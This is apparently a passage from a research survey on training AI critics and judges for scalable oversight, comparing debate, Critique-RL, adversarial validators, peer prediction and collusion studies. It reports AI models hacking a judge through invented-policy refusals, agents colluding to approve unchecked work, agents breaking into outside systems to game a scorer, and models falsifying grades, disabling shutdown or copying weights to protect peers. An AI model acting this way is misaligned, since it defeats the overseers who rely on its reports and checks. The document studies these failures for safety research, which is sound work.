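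Best-of-N cannot test whether a critic becomes outdated as the proposer trains, because the solutions all come from the same unchanging model. Even heavy selection produces only mistakes that the model was already making. Arcadia Alignment's result is therefore better evidence about early training, before the proposer has learned anything new, than about later training, when Google DeepMind's baseline went wrong.

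The critics also began with different instructions. Arcadia Alignment's critic was not allowed to concede, and its prompt told it to look for specific inputs or steps that fail. Google DeepMind's honest broker often conceded at first, and training turned it into an opponent. A better prompt might therefore achieve part of what that training did. The paper does not report which prompt its frozen critics used, how good they were at finding errors, or any accuracy figures for them, so the evidence is too thin to support the word "essential".

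When the proposer and critic share weights, practice at finding errors may also make the model better at solving problems. A proposer trained against a frozen critic gets no such practice, so the advantage of training both roles together could come from that practice rather than from the critic's ability to adapt.

A clearer test would give the proposer and critic separate weights and keep the judge, the problems and the learning rate the same throughout. One critic would stay frozen, a second would train alongside the proposer, and a third would be frozen but periodically replaced with a newer copy of the second. If the third did as well as the second, developers would not need to train the proposer and critic at the same time. They could also check each new copy for judge hacking before using it, which they cannot do with a critic that changes at every step.

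## Peer critique as a training signal

A critic rewarded by a frozen judge learns to persuade that judge. Several methods published in 2026 reward the critic for something else, such as giving advice that leads to a better second answer or finding a fault that an outside check confirms. In most of these methods, the reward ultimately depends on known correct answers.

A critique can enter training as part of the reward or as context for another attempt. Suppose a critic points out that the solution ending in 70 counts the multiples of 10 twice. If a model turns this objection into a low score for the solution, the critique is part of the reward. If the proposer reads the objection and tries again, and a program compares the new answer with the known answer, 60, the critique is context and the known answer sets the reward. A bad critique does more harm as part of the reward, because the proposer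 then learns from a wrong score. As context, it may lead the proposer to a wrong answer, but the program won't reward that answer.

### A judge that reasons before it scores

In the simplest arrangement, one model is both critic and judge. It works through an answer's strengths and faults in its private reasoning, then gives a score that becomes the proposer's reward. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this reasoning makes a judge harder to hack on requests with no answer key, such as advice or creative writing.

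They needed a substitute for ground truth and chose a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, whose scores from 0 to 9 counted as correct by definition. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to reproduce these scores from about 164,000 examples. Some of these judges gave a score immediately. Others learned to imitate gpt-oss's written reasoning as well as its scores, then went through reinforcement learning with the reward

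1 − (ŝ − s)² / 81,

where s is gpt-oss's score and ŝ is the judge's. Each finished judge then supplied the reward for training proposers with 4 to 8 billion parameters. To measure progress, gpt-oss scored the proposers' answers to 1,000 new requests.

The judges that scored immediately were easy to hack. The rewards they gave proposers climbed to about 9, while gpt-oss's scores for the same proposers rose at first and then fell. Larger judges only delayed the fall. For proposers trained with the reasoning judges, gpt-oss's scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then quickly.

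The researchers read the outputs of one of these successful proposers, a Llama model, and found that it had stopped answering requests. Asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful, it refused, citing platform policy, and added a line marking the end of its response. It then wrote an evaluation that praised the refusal and quoted an invented policy banning this kind of essay. The researchers inspected 100 outputs and found the same strategy throughout. They also rewrote gpt-oss's instructions to warn against the trick, but the trick still worked.

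The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which judges the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark by comparing a model's answers with those of a reference model. The trained 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, but a version trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers scored 86.2% on them. Proposers trained from two other base models did not reach the same level on the benchmark.

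Liu and colleagues also measured how closely each judge agreed with gpt-oss before any proposer trained against it. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, so 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Judge | Agreement with gpt-oss | gpt-oss's scores for the trained proposers |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, scores immediately | 87.8 | Rise, then fall |
| 14B, scores immediately using gpt-oss's criteria for each request | 89.7 | Rise, then fall |
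| 8B, reasons, never saw gpt-oss's reasoning | 86.0 | Rise, then fall |
| 4B, reasons, imitated gpt-oss's reasoning | 85.9 | Keep rising |
| 8B, reasons, imitated gpt-oss's reasoning | 89.3 | Keep rising |

Agreement on ordinary answers did not predict what happened in training. The judges in the last two rows had learned to reason like gpt-oss and probably acquired its weaknesses along with its standards, so a proposer that learned to exploit the small judge would also have learned to exploit the large one. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it accounts for both the rising scores and the worthless answers, such as the top-scoring refusal to write the essay.

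Reasoning may well make a judge more accurate, but in this arrangement the criticism is part of the judge's own reasoning, and nobody checks whether it describes the answer correctly.

### Paying for a better second answer

In *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a proposer solves a mathematics problem, and a critic judges each step, gives a verdict on the answer and suggests changes. The proposer then writes a second answer with the critique as context, and a program compares both answers with the known one. Training updates only the critic, which in the main experiments starts from the same base model as the proposer but has its own weights.

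An obvious way to reward the critic is to give it 1 if the proposer's second answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Xi and colleagues found that this made the critic too cautious, so that it mostly encouraged the proposer to keep its first answer. They also tried rewarding only improvement, by subtracting 1 when the first answer was already right. The critic remained too cautious, as one would expect. It can't affect the first answer, so the subtraction is the same for every critique of that answer and doesn't change which critique earns the most reward.

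The critic then received a reward of 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one and only 0.2 for keeping a right answer right. This critic was too aggressive: it corrected more wrong answers but also persuaded the proposer to abandon more right ones.

A calculation shows how the rewards can produce these habits. Suppose an objection leads the proposer to fix 30% of wrong answers and spoil 30% of right ones, while approval changes nothing. If the critic gets a reward of 1 for any right second answer, it should object only when it thinks the first answer is less than 50% likely to be right. If it still gets 1 when a wrong answer is fixed but only 0.2 when a right answer is kept, it should object whenever that probability is below 83%. Neither scheme directly rewards the critic for knowing which answers are right. In the experiments, the critic got better at recognising one kind of answer,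 right or wrong, and worse at recognising the other.

Critique-RL trains the critic partly as a judge. In the first stage, the critic gets a reward of 1 if its verdict on the initial answer matches ground truth, and its advice is not rewarded. In the second stage, it gets 1 if the revised answer is right and a smaller bonus for a correct verdict, with a penalty for drifting too far from the first-stage critic.

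The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH, a standard set of competition problems. CTRL is an earlier method that rewards the critic based only on the second answer.

| Critic | Accuracy of final answer | Accuracy of critic's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | |
| Trained by imitation | 51.8% | 67.6% |
| CTRL | 53.9% | 71.4% |
| Critique-RL | 58.4% | 85.2% |

Xi and colleagues report that Critique-RL gives this model a 9-point gain over having no critic, averaged over three sets of problems. The average gain over CTRL is 3.9 points. Most of the improvement may not require a separate critic, since SCoRe, which trains one model to correct its own answers, reached 56.5% on MATH. SCoRe had the advantage of training the proposer, which Critique-RL leaves frozen.

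Critique-RL gives the two roles separate weights, but by design it combines criticism and judgment in both the critic's output and its reward. This works because ground truth supplies the reward for both. Kenton and colleagues' critic improved only slowly when its reward depended on a frozen judge reaching the correct verdict. The critic in Xi and colleagues' Critique-RL needs to influence only a proposer that has learned to follow critiques, which is probably easier than persuading a judge.

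### Choosing what to check

The adversarial method of Wu and colleagues gives the critic a narrower job. For example, the proposer writes a short biography, and the critic picks out one claim that is probably wrong. An outside validator then checks whether the biography contains that claim and whether Wikipedia supports it. If the claim is in the biography and false, the critic earns 1 and the proposer 0. Otherwise, the scores are reversed. For code, the critic proposes a test case that the program may fail.

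Let R(c) be 1 if an answer meets requirement c and 0 if it doesn't. If the answer must meet every requirement, it is acceptable only when the product of all the R(c) is 1. The method relies on this product being equal to the smallest R(c), so one failed requirement is enough to reject the answer. The critic tries to find such a requirement without checking the whole list, which may be infinite for a computer program.

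The next table shows the results for eight-sentence biographies written by a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters. FactScore is the share of stated facts that are correct.

| Training | Correct facts | Wrong facts | FactScore | Validator calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | |
| Rewards from a fixed reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | |
| Validator checks every fact | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
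| Critic chooses the fact to check | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

The critic cut validator calls by a factor of 5.7. This is a stronger result than the small improvement in FactScore, since the model also stated slightly fewer correct facts than it did when the validator checked everything. The critic's skill matters a great deal because about 3 in 27 facts were wrong by the end of training, so a critic choosing at random would find an error only 11% of the time.

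On programming problems, the saving was larger and the improvement was again small. The method ran about 192,000 tests in training, compared with 7.86 million for a method that used all the available tests. Part of this saving came from training on 2,000 problems instead of about 22,000. Average scores over several benchmarks were 53.2 against 52.3 with one version of a Qwen model, and 56.6 against 55.9 with another version of the same model.

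#### Why this division of labour is the cleanest

The critic chooses where to look for a fault, the validator decides whether the alleged fault is real, and a fixed rule uses that decision to set the rewards for the critic and the proposer. The validator doesn't weigh the critic's argument, so the critic gains nothing by writing at length or claiming to have found a decisive error. If the accusation is false, the reward goes to the proposer instead of the critic. Doubly-efficient debate divides the work in much the same way.

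The validator also has an easier task than most of the judges described so far, because it assesses only one claim rather than the whole biography. But it has to be reliable. When Wu and colleagues replaced the validator's decisions with random ones, a smaller Qwen model scored 0.607 on FactScore after training, slightly below its 0.619 before training.

This arrangement suits tasks with separate requirements that something other than the critic can check. It works for the facts in a biography, which can be checked against reference works, and for programs, which a computer can run. It should also work for formal proofs. It mostly doesn't work for essays, since no outside check can establish that an essay's central argument is unconvincing. Business plans pose a similar problem, because a plan might contain only true statements and still be bad.

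Even on suitable tasks, the proposer can avoid errors by leaving things out, and a validator that checks only what was written can't penalise omissions. This seems to have happened when Wu and colleagues froze the critic. The smaller Qwen model then reached a FactScore of 0.825, compared with 0.817 when the critic kept training, but it stated only 17.8 correct facts per biography instead of 21.6. Continuing to train the critic therefore made the biographies fuller but not more accurate.

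The case for continuing to train the critic is clearer for code. At first, 42.3% of the frozen critic's test cases exposed a real error, but this fell to 33.9% within three rounds as the proposer adapted. When the critic kept training, the rate stayed above 39%. The proposer's score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, reached 93.3% with the continually trained critic and 92.1% with the frozen one.

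### Comparing peers with one another

In some methods, the critic reads other models' solutions and writes its own solution instead of a critique, and a program checks the answer. *Competitive Cross-Model RL with Implicit Rival Grading of Reasoning* (2026) describes one such method, Agon, which trains two models that share a frozen base and differ only in small sets of additional weights. One model drafts a solution. The other, the challenger, reads a summary of the draft that omits the final answer and then solves the problem itself. The models swap roles at every training step.

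Apart from a small reward for correct formatting, the drafter's reward depends only on whether its answer is right. The challenger gets 2 points for a right answer and another 1 if the draft was wrong. Its reward therefore uses ground truth twice, to check its own answer and to check the draft.

The researchers tested Agon on 300 hard mathematics problems, using a very small Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters.

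| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 23% |
| Standard training on correct answers | 30% |
| Training to revise its own solution | 32% |
| Training to use the other model's solution, no bonus | 46% |
| Agon, with the bonus | 61% |

The differences are large, but each figure comes from a single training run. For methods with two models, the researchers tried each model as the drafter and reported the better arrangement. They chose it using the same 300 problems, which somewhat favours these methods.

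In Agon, neither model gives a grade, and the drafter loses nothing when the challenger exploits a mistake in its work, so it is misleading to describe the models as rivals grading each other's reasoning. The Agon paper acknowledges that the bonus may help simply by giving more weight to problems that are hard to solve after reading a bad draft. The experiments can't separate this explanation from the effect of competition.

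#### Credit above the proposers' average

Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MADA-RL*, use three proposers and three critics, all based on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The proposers answer a mathematics problem independently, and each critic reads all three answers before giving its own. In training, the critic's credit depends on how the proposers did on the same problem. Leaving out a small adjustment for length, it is

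credit = 2 × (critic's result − proposers' average accuracy),

where the critic's result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If one of the three proposers is right, their average accuracy is 1/3. A critic that answers correctly then gets 2 × (1 − 1/3), or 1.33, and one that answers wrongly gets 2 × (0 − 1/3), or −0.67.

| Proposers with the right answer | Credit if the critic is right | Credit if the critic is wrong | Difference |
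|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2 |
| 1 of 3 | 1.33 | −0.67 | 2 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.67 | −1.33 | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.00 | −2.00 | 2 |

A critic gains as much credit by being right instead of wrong on an easy problem as on a hard one, since the last column is the same in every row. It therefore has no stronger incentive to be right when the proposers are wrong, even though it gets the most credit for succeeding where every proposer failed and none for repeating an answer that all of them had right.

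Xi and colleagues' reward for improvement had the same problem. The critic can't change how accurate the proposers were, so adding or subtracting their accuracy in its reward doesn't change the direction of training on average, though it can affect how noisy individual updates are. The Agon paper makes this argument about a version of its own reward that subtracted the drafter's result. That version reached 49%, little better than the 46% without any competition. Agon's bonus avoids the problem because the challenger gets it only for a right answer. When the draft was wrong, the bonus increases the difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer from 2 to 3.

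Pulici and colleagues' results are consistent with this argument. Their system averaged 41.9% on five sets of mathematics problems, compared with 41.1% when the critics trained with the standard baseline, the average reward of several attempts by the same critic. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.095). They also report that their critics corrected the proposers' consensus on 19.6% of questions, more than any other model in the critic's role. This is weak support for the new baseline, because the untrained model did so on 18.5% of questions and one of the other models on 19.3%.

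### Where the gains come from

#### More attempts

All of these methods produce extra answers when people use the trained system, except Wu and colleagues' adversarial critic and the reasoning judge. Extra answers help even without good criticism. In Pulici and colleagues' experiments, the untrained model averaged 36.1% when it answered alone. Putting untrained copies of it into all six roles raised the average to 39.9%, and training raised it to 41.9%. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from the six-role arrangement, which used almost 34,000 tokens per question. Pulici and colleagues did not compare this arrangement with simpler uses of the same computation, such as voting among independent answers.

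A proposer's accuracy can improve even when its critic judges answers poorly. In an additional experiment, Xi and colleagues paired their critics with a stronger reasoning model as the proposer on TheoremQA, a set of university-level questions. The proposer got 21.6% right without a critic and 29.8% with a critic trained only by imitation, although that critic's verdicts were correct just 24.4% of the time. A critic that approved every answer would have been correct nearly as often. Most of the improvement probably came from writing the answer out again. Critique-RL more than doubled the accuracy of the verdicts but raised the proposer's accuracy only to 30.4%.

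#### The content of the critique

Other comparisons show that the content of critiques does matter. When a program supplied the verdicts on MATH and the critics only gave advice, the 7-billion-parameter proposer reached 55.7% accuracy with the critic trained by imitation, 57.6% with CTRL and 63.1% with Critique-RL. The proposer and the information about which answers were wrong were the same in each case, so the differences must come mainly from the advice.

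Xi and colleagues also trained a proposer directly on correct answers and chose its final answer by a vote among twelve attempts. This reached 56.8%, below the 58.4% from a single round of answer, critique and revision with Critique-RL. Agon also outperformed extra computation alone, scoring 26 points higher than a model with standard training that used the same two passes to revise its own answer. In Agon, however, the useful content was another model's solution rather than a critique.

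In *Learning from Self-Debate*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) offer a theoretical explanation of why content matters. They model each participant in a discussion as holding beliefs about which answer is right and updating them after seeing the others' answers. If participants only count how many peers gave each answer, and those peers are on average as well informed as they are, the expected belief in the right answer stays the same from round to round, so discussion achieves no more than a vote could. The expected belief rises only if the participants' own examination of the solutions favours the right answer more strongly than their existing beliefs do.

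Even then, the model predicts that each round helps less than the one before. Participants also become more alike as they read the same solutions, which makes voting less useful. The paper estimates the number of effectively independent voters as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where N is the number of participants and ρ is the correlation between their answers. Five participants with a correlation of 0.5 count as only about 1.7 independent voters.

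*Learning from Self-Debate* uses this analysis to motivate a training method. One model generates several solutions, reads two of them and answers again. Here too, the solutions are context and the reward depends on ground truth, with 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. In one version, the two solutions always come from the model's most common and second most common answers, in random order. The model can't reliably earn the reward by trusting whichever comes first, so it has to examine the reasoning. The paper reports improvements in debates and when the model works alone.

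#### Correct answers

Critique-RL did better than CTRL, and Agon better than standard training, even though the weaker methods had the same known answers, so the answers don't explain these improvements. They do explain why the critics in these methods had little to gain from deception, since a critic whose reward depends on a correct second answer can mislead the proposer only by lowering its own reward. Weak critics whose advice a stronger model learns from also had little to gain, because Jin and colleagues used correct answers to filter the critiques.

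When answers are known, a trained critic can add a few percentage points beyond the gain from extra attempts, at least for the small models used in most of these experiments. The benefit was smaller with a stronger proposer. A 7-billion-parameter critic trained with Critique-RL raised a 72-billion-parameter proposer's accuracy on 500 MATH problems from 79.1% to 80.3%, while the other critics added at most 0.3 points.

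#### Tasks without known answers

Much less is known about tasks without correct answers, where scalable oversight is most needed. Xi and colleagues tried Critique-RL on summaries of news articles, using a reward model in place of ground truth. The summaries' average score rose from 19.7 without a critic to 19.9 with an untrained critic and 20.8 with a trained one. The critic also learned to predict the reward model's ratings, and its average error on a ten-point scale fell from 2.8 points to 1.0.

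The reward model that trained the critic also measured the improvement, so the experiment can't show whether the summaries improved or only scored higher. The made-up policies in Liu, Yu and colleagues' experiment also raised scores. Reward hacking may be harder in the summary experiment, because the proposer was frozen and the critic could affect the summaries only through its advice. But the reward would not have discouraged advice that exploited the reward model.

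Wu and colleagues' method checks single claims in a biography against a source, so it needs no model answer for the whole biography. This could extend training to many long answers that nobody has graded, but it misses qualities that can't be checked one claim at a time, such as whether the biography gives a fair picture of its subject.

Researchers could test the other methods by hiding the correct answers during training and using them only to measure the result, as Kenton and colleagues did with debate. For example, a critic trained with Critique-RL could earn its reward from a model judge on mathematics problems, and researchers could then use the correct answers to check whether the second answers improved. Another option is to drop the judge and reward models for agreeing with one another. This needs no correct answers either, but it also rewards models for making the same mistake.

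## Collusion and shared error among proposer, critic and judge

A reward for agreement is the same whether two models agree on the truth or on a mistake. They may agree on a mistake because they collude or because their errors are correlated. Models that collude coordinate against the purpose of the check. For example, a critic might keep quiet about a flaw because it gains when the answer is accepted. Correlated errors require no coordination or motive. The critic and judge may both miss a flaw because they learned from similar data.

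Collusion and shared error both let a wrong answer pass without objection, but the remedies differ. Better incentives can lead a critic to report a flaw it has found, but they do little about a flaw that no model in the protocol can detect.

### Missing the same flaws

Suppose a critic and a judge examine the same 100 flawed answers, and each would miss 20 of the flaws on its own. Assume that the judge confirms every real flaw the critic reports, so an answer passes only if both miss its flaw. If their errors are independent, about 4 answers pass (0.2 × 0.2 × 100). If they miss the same flaws, 20 pass, as many as if the judge had worked alone. Measuring each model's accuracy separately would not reveal the difference.

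Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a measure of where two models lie between these extremes. It compares how often they agree with how often they would agree if their errors were independent:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The critic and judge in the example agree when both catch a flaw or both miss it, so their chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

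| Observed agreement | κ | Flaws that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | 0 | 4% |
| 84% | 0.5 | 12% |
| 100% | 1 | 20% |

On multiple-choice questions, the measure treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, not just its first choice.

Model judges tend to favour their own writing, a finding Goel and colleagues credit to Panickssery and colleagues and to Liu and colleagues, both in 2024. Some public leaderboards responded by leaving the judge model out of the ranking. To test whether that is enough, Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark other models' answers to 8,707 hard questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84. One large Qwen judge accepted 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those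 from a much larger Llama model, although the small Qwen model scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%.

Some of that correlation reflects ability, since accurate models resemble accurate judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but remained significant.

A judge model's tendency to favor models similar to itself is called affinity bias, after the tendency of human recruiters to prefer candidates like themselves. Shared error could produce the same result without the preference that the name implies. A judge without an answer key has to rely on its own knowledge, so if it would give the same wrong answer as the model it is marking, it will accept that answer however it is written.

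Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped beyond chance. This overlap can cancel the benefit of greater accuracy. Hypothetically, two models that each miss 20% of flaws independently would together let 4% through, while two better models that each miss only 10% but have a κ of 0.5 would let 5.5% through. The models studied date from early 2025 or before, and the tests were all multiple-choice, so the trend may not hold for current models or for written critiques.

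Differences between models help in training too. When Goel and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, the strong models improved more on tasks where they and the weaker models made different mistakes.

An obvious precaution is to use a critic and judge from different developers. Some of the debate experiments described earlier did this, but none changed the judge's model family while keeping its ability the same, so they cannot show how much the precaution helps. The trend that Goel and colleagues found appears between models from different developers, which suggests that such models may still make the same mistakes.

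### Two critics paid to agree

Whether collusion is worthwhile depends on the rewards. Suppose a developer without an answer key gives two critics a reward of 1 each whenever they agree on whether a solution contains a flaw. Each critic is right 80% of the time, independently of the other. If both report honestly, they agree 68% of the time, so each receives 0.68 on average, compared with 1 if both always report no flaw.

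They can reach that outcome without communicating. If only 10% of the solutions are flawed, a critic that thinks it has found a flaw is right 31% of the time. An honest partner will then report a flaw with a probability of 38%, so the critic's average reward is 0.38 if it reports the flaw and 0.62 if it hides it. Flaws become rarer as training improves the proposer.

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed a repair in 2005, called peer prediction. The developer no longer pays for matching reports. Instead, it turns each critic's report into a forecast of what the other critic will report, and pays for the accuracy of the forecast. In the example, a report of a flaw becomes a forecast of 38% that the other critic will report one, and a report of no flaw becomes a forecast of 22%. One suitable payment is

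1 − (outcome − forecast)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the other critic reports a flaw and 0 if it does not. A critic that has seen a flaw and expects honesty from its partner now earns 0.763 on average by reporting the flaw and 0.735 by hiding it.

A critic now does best by being honest when its partner is honest, provided the developer knows how common flaws are and how often the critics err. But two critics can still earn more by colluding, since they get 0.953 each if both always report no flaw and average 0.813 if both are honest.

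A further variant pays 1 when the critics' reports on the same solution agree and subtracts 1 when their reports on two different solutions agree. Two critics that always report no flaw earn 1 − 1 = 0. If half the solutions are flawed, honest critics earn 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18. This removes the reward for always giving the same report, but it doesn't address shared error, because the reports alone can't be used to distinguish shared bias from shared knowledge. If both critics are biased to approve every long solution and reject every short one, and half the solutions are long, they earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

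Several papers on peer prediction suggest other difficulties in training critics. Burrell and Schoenebeck (2022), in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, note that research has concentrated on resistance to strategic reporting, and propose also judging these methods by a property related to the fairness of the rewards people actually receive. This could matter for training because honesty gains the critic in the example less than 0.03 per report, which noise could easily hide. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Binary-Report Peer Prediction for Real-Valued Signal Spaces*, point out that the guarantees typically assume participants observe one of a few distinct signals, whereas real participants see much more and compress it into a report. A critic does this when it decides how serious a fault must be before it counts.

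According to *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026), a paper on collusion in scientific peer review, research on honest reporting by reviewers has mostly studied those with no interest in any specific outcome. A critic rewarded for winning a debate has such an interest.

### Agents that check each other's work

Language models can learn to approve each other's work even when their instructions forbid it. Shi, Zhang and Yang showed this in 2026 with a game played over ten episodes, in which two agents each complete a task and then check the other's work. An agent may accept the work only after reading the complete log of how its partner did it. But the log is too long to fit in the messages the agents can send, so the rules always require rejection. After each verdict, the agents learn whether it matched the true quality of the work, and a match earns 10 points.

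Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) calculated the incentive to accept work unread in *PROVE*. In their version, the agents' work is right about 87% of the time, so accepting it unread earns 8.7 points on average and rejecting it earns 1.3. Agents follow the rule at first. After several episodes of being told that their rejections were wrong, they write themselves notes that relax the rule, then begin to accept the work. In the original study, pairs came to accept each other's work without the log in 93.6% of runs across ten models.

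Some pairs agreed openly to waive the rule, while in others each agent separately drifted into ignoring it. This behavior is neither a plot nor a shared blind spot. Most of the work they accepted was right, but nobody had checked it, so the approvals gave no protection against the work that was wrong.

Punishing an agent for accepting bad work is a poor solution. If p is the chance that the work is right, and the ordinary reward for a verdict is 1, Luo and colleagues show that the extra penalty has to exceed

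(4p − 2) / (1 − p).

That is about 11 when p is 87% and 196 when p is 99%, so the incentive to skip the check grows as the agents get better at their tasks.

Luo and colleagues therefore based the reward on evidence. An agent gets −1 for accepting without the log and 0 for rejecting without it. With the log, it gets 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. After training, the share of episodes in which both agents accepted without evidence fell from 65.0% to 1.0%, with no detectable loss in task performance. The agents accepted as often as before when they had the log, so they had not simply learned to reject everything. A program checks whether the evidence is present, as the validator does in Wu and colleagues' method, so persuasive wording does not increase the reward. The training still used ground truth to reward verdicts on work that an agent had properly checked.

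Collusion is hard to stop from outside once it has started. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) saved the histories of pairs that had begun to collude in the same game, 15 for each of three models from different developers, then resumed them under changed conditions. After a notice that rewards had stopped, the pairs still accepted each other's unverified work in 56%, 100% and 97% of episodes. Wiping both agents' memories at that point ended the collusion completely.

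Cahyono also replaced one agent in each pair with a fresh agent from another developer while the rewards continued. Collusion returned within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs, compared with 38 of 90 when both agents were fresh. Mixing model families did not prevent collusion, since the new agent learned from the same feedback as the one it replaced. The most reliable fix was to let the complete log through, which made the rule possible to follow. The agents that had colluded then accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work. Cahyono selected pairs that had already colluded within ten episodes, so the rates probably overstate how persistent collusion would be in general.

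### What opposed payoffs rule out

In this game, both agents gain when they approve each other's work. Debate prevents this when the proposer and critic split a fixed reward, because one can gain only if the other loses. If the critic hides a flaw and this raises the proposer's reward from 0.25 to 0.75, the critic's own reward falls by 0.50. Taking turns to lose doesn't help them, because the total over many rounds is also fixed.

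This argument covers only the rewards the developer sets. Suppose the critic also has a goal that is met if the judge accepts the false answer, and that meeting it is worth as much to the critic as a reward of 0.60. The critic then does better by staying silent, and if the proposer has the same goal, both gain. When one model plays both roles, as in the work of Kenton and colleagues, the two are likely to share any such goal. It would not necessarily show in the verdicts. The hidden signals that Holland and colleagues described leave the verdict correct, so two debaters could both use them without either losing any reward.

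There is some evidence that models have aims of this kind. Luo and colleagues write that in July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation during a security evaluation set up a shared message board and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated independently and concluded that the agents' aim was to get the automatic scorer to mark impossible tasks as solved.

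#### Inflating a peer's score

Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, tested more directly whether a model will distort an assessment to protect another model. They told each model about its past dealings with a second AI agent and gave it a task that affected that agent's future. All eight models sometimes acted to protect the peer from shutdown without being asked. Some deliberately put errors in their responses, and others disabled the shutdown mechanism or copied the peer's weights to another server. The behaviour was more common when the peer had been cooperative, but also occurred when the model recognised the peer as uncooperative.

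*Peer Preservation in LLMs: A Replication and Deep Dive* (2026) describes the grading tests. In one, the model summarises a year of financial results produced by its peer and grades them from A to C. The results show steady losses, which earn a C under the guidelines, and a C means shutdown. In another, the model scores 20 of the peer's outputs, which the researchers designed to fall below the pass mark. Both tests check whether the model gives a better score than the evidence allows.

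The replication covered five of the eight models, with 50 runs per condition. It confirmed that models tilt their assessments in a peer's favour, and more so when the peer is cooperative, but it did not confirm the size of the effect. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original rates, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Another model scored many of the transcripts, and the researchers checked only a sample of 50 by hand.

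The replication also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across the four models tested, protection of the human and of the AI did not differ significantly. This counts against the idea that models are loyal to other AIs in particular. They may be reluctant to harm whoever they are assessing, which would still make their scores unreliable.

The assessor in these tests knew what a low score would lead to. A developer could keep that information from a critic, which would be another use for limiting what each role can see, although a capable model might guess it.

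### Settling disagreements before the judge sees them

If making models oppose each other causes problems, one alternative is to let them cooperate openly. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, start with two strong models that have given different answers to an expert-level question. The models take up to five turns. In each turn, both look for the crux (the premise or step on which they differ), and each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. A weaker judge reads the exchange and gives the verdict. In the debates used for comparison, each model had to defend its first answer throughout.

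The test used 620 questions on which the models disagreed and one model was right. The table shows averages over two pairs of models, three sets of questions and two judges.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Judge after debate | 49.2% |
| Judge after reading two independent arguments | 57.0% |
| Judge after disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Stronger of the two models, no judge | 64.6% |

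Cooperation beat debate in 10 of the 12 conditions, but a developer who knew which model was stronger would have done slightly better on average by using that model's answers directly, without the discussion or the judge. The results differed between pairs. The protocol reached 67.6% with GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, above the stronger model's 64.9%, but only 56.5% with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, well below the stronger model's 64.4%.

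A second experiment gives stronger evidence that the discussion helps. Jiang and colleagues balanced the questions so that each model was initially right about half the time, so always following one of them would give about 50% accuracy. Across the 12 conditions, the judge's accuracy averaged about 59% after disagreement resolution and 42% after debate. In disagreement resolution, the models evidently persuaded each other of the truth more often than of falsehoods.

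The models, however, effectively decided the verdict themselves. They reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, one of the two main judges, adopted their answer in 605 of 607. If they agreed on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, neither model was left to argue against it before the judge. On the hardest questions, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 63.6% of the time before talking to GPT-4o, but the judges were right only about 38% of the time afterwards.

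The protocol lets a model admit a mistake, which a debater with a fixed position cannot do. But it removes the one participant with a reason to look for errors that the others share. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow their instructions and reason reliably, and say that a dishonest model would defeat either protocol. They also found that the advantage disappears with better judges. The weakest gained 6.3 points from cooperation, while stronger ones did about 3 points better with debate.

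### Safeguards borrowed from human institutions

Competition authorities and auditors have long experience of people who agree to defeat a check. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, sort their methods into five groups and suggest a counterpart for each:

| Human measure | Example | Possible counterpart for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
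| Sanctions | Fines, exclusion from contracts | Lower rewards, loss of tools or access |
| Leniency | Immunity for the first firm to confess | Immunity for the first agent to report the others |
| Monitoring | Statistical checks on bids | Checks on logs and messages |
| Market design | Sealed bids | Limits on what agents can learn about each other |
| Governance | Independent observers, staff rotation | Outside oversight, replacement of agents |

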